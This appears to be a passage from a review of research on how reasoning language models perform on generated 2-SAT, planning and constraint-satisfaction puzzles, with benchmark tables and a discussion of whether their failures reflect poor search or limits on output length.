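*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses 2-SAT, a logic problem that ordinary programs solve quickly. The task is to make each statement in a list true or false so that every rule holds. Each rule has the form "A or B", where either part may be negated, and is equivalent to two implications. For example, "not A or B" means that if A is true, so is B, and if B is false, so is A. The puzzle is impossible exactly when these implications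 lead from some statement to its opposite and back again.

When a program wrote each rule in a fixed sentence pattern, such as "either Ana is on the Blue team or Ben is on the Red team", the choice among six patterns made little difference to accuracy. When a language model instead rewrote each rule as a paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story, accuracy fell by about 25 points. Es-sebbani and colleagues think the models had trouble extracting the rules from the stories.

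Some of the stories may also have changed the puzzle, because a language model checked them for lost information and could have missed errors. If it missed errors in only 1 percent of rules, about 40 percent of 50-rule puzzles would contain at least one wrong rule. The study's other changes don't have this problem. Shuffling the rules, which can't affect the answer, changed accuracy significantly but didn't always lower it.

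The 2-SAT study also shows that saying a solution exists is much easier than finding one. On one type of solvable puzzle with 50 rules, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B labeled every puzzle "solvable" but gave a valid solution only 8.3 percent of the time. Since all these puzzles have solutions, a model that always answered "solvable" would also score 100 percent on judging solvability.

### Other puzzles, and training on puzzles

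A model that scores well on some planning problems can score poorly on others. Gemini-2.5-flash averaged 74.7 percent on the four sets of classical planning problems that La Malfa and colleagues used. On two other planning problems, it solved 10.5 percent of puzzles in which robots paint a floor in a pattern, and 5.2 percent of puzzles about serving sandwiches to children, some of whom can't eat gluten. The sets may also differ in size and difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure only how well planning carries over.

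*Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models more broadly, using generators for 25 NP-complete problems. Raising the difficulty pushed the scores of leading models of early 2025 below 10 percent. We can learn little from that alone, because a generator without an upper limit will eventually produce problems too hard for any solver. The more interesting result is that the ranking of models was fairly stable, with DeepSeek-R1 ahead on most of the problems. As problems got harder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 also wrote more and then less, as Shojaee and colleagues had found on their puzzles.

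Training tests this more directly. If reinforcement learning on generated puzzles teaches a general skill, the trained model should improve on problems it didn't train on. Collections such as REASONING GYM make this training easy to set up, and several groups have trained models on NP-complete problems to try to improve their general reasoning.

The gains described in earlier sections are on puzzles similar to those used in training. For example, Ni and colleagues' small model improved at the Game of 24 after training on Countdown puzzles with other targets, so only the numbers changed.

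When a model is weak at the original task, even a small change to the task can lower its score further. Bernier and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on power-grid problems, rewarding readable answers and the share of constraints met. This brought modest gains on some grids, but on the smallest grid one trained model met 6.25 percent of the power-flow constraints, slightly fewer than before training, and 3.19 percent when one line was out of service. Ordinary training on solved examples improved the format of the answers but not whether they obeyed the physics.

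A good transfer experiment needs a comparison model trained for just as long on something other than puzzles, because any training can teach a model to write longer answers or follow the answer format. Either habit could raise scores on other tasks without improving search. Gandhi and colleagues found that Llama benefited as much from worked examples with wrong answers as from those with correct ones, which suggests that such habits account for part of what puzzle training teaches.

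### Constraint problems in 2026

Two 2026 tests measure how well newer models solve constraint problems without a solver. In one, *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a business problem, such as scheduling staff or routing delivery vehicles, and has to return a complete solution in one reply. The test has 200 problems in ten areas. A checker tests every constraint and compares the result with the best possible one, as proved by the solver Gurobi. A solution is feasible if it breaks no constraint, and optimal if it is also within 0.1 percent of Gurobi's result.

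| Model | Feasible | Feasible and optimal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 8.5% |

Tso and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding any solution that obeys all the rules, because the solutions that obeyed them averaged 89 to 96 percent of the best possible value. They add that getting within 5 or 10 percent of the best value is fairly easy on many hard problems.

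Results differed greatly between areas, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.2-pro found feasible solutions to all 20 facility-location problems, which involve choosing where to open sites and which customers each should serve, but to none of the 20 crew-assignment problems. Across all six models, only one of 120 crew assignments was feasible. No model found an optimal answer to any facility-location or vehicle-routing problem. When every model scores zero, the problems may be very hard, but this can also happen when models apply a rule differently from the checker, as with the flight days in NATURAL PLAN. Tso and colleagues list misread durations among the common errors.

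*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026), released in May, is the second test. Its puzzles come from 39 families, including graph problems and scheduling. The model must either give a solution or say correctly that none exists. There are 266 puzzles in the easier set and 329 in the harder one. The models also attempted the harder set with a Python tool that included general solvers, for up to eight rounds.

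| Model | Easier set, no tools | Harder set, no tools | Harder set, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.0% | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 81.2% | 47.4% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.7% | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.2% | 39.5% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.1% | 35.9% | 59.9% |
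| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.4% | 34.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.6% | 24.9% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.9% | 8.5% | 31.9% |

The harder set contains only puzzles that at least one leading model had failed, which lowers the scores by design. The scores are useful for comparing models but don't show how often a model would fail on a typical constraint puzzle. Answering "no solution" every time would score 30.7 percent, which is higher than the scores of three of the models without tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended reasoning, which probably accounts for much of its low score and its 52-point gain from tools.

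The number of solutions mattered here, as it does in Countdown. Without tools, the twelve models averaged 61.1 percent on graph-building puzzles, which tend to have many solutions, and 29.0 percent on the rest, which often have only one. Both tables are somewhat out of date because the leading companies have released stronger models since May.

### Missing search or other limits

Shojaee and colleagues interpret such failures as evidence that models lack a general ability to solve problems. Lawsen and others attribute them to limits on output length, small errors that add up over a long answer, or unfamiliar puzzles. For Hanoi, the second interpretation is much stronger because the puzzle needs almost no search.

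Familiarity also matters. Models managed a hundred moves in Tower of Hanoi but failed at River Crossing after a few, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest this is because the web has fewer examples of River Crossing. But Gemini-3-flash solved 97 percent of the disguised Blocksworld puzzles in La Malfa and colleagues' tests, so unfamiliar wording doesn't make every model fail.

The two readings are harder to separate on problems that do need search. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts to solve puzzles directly and found that 93 had run out of tokens before settling on an answer. The model had used up its tokens by listing as many candidate solutions as it could and rechecking each step several times. A model that ruled out bad branches early would have needed far less text, so what looks like a limit on length can be a symptom of poor search.

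More tokens would help such a model for a while, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with puzzle size, so each added city or item uses up more of the extra budget. To tell the two limits apart, researchers could test the same model with several token budgets at each puzzle size and measure how much larger a puzzle it solves each time the budget doubles. With each doubling, a model that prunes well should solve puzzles several sizes larger, while one that mostly lists candidates would gain about one size.
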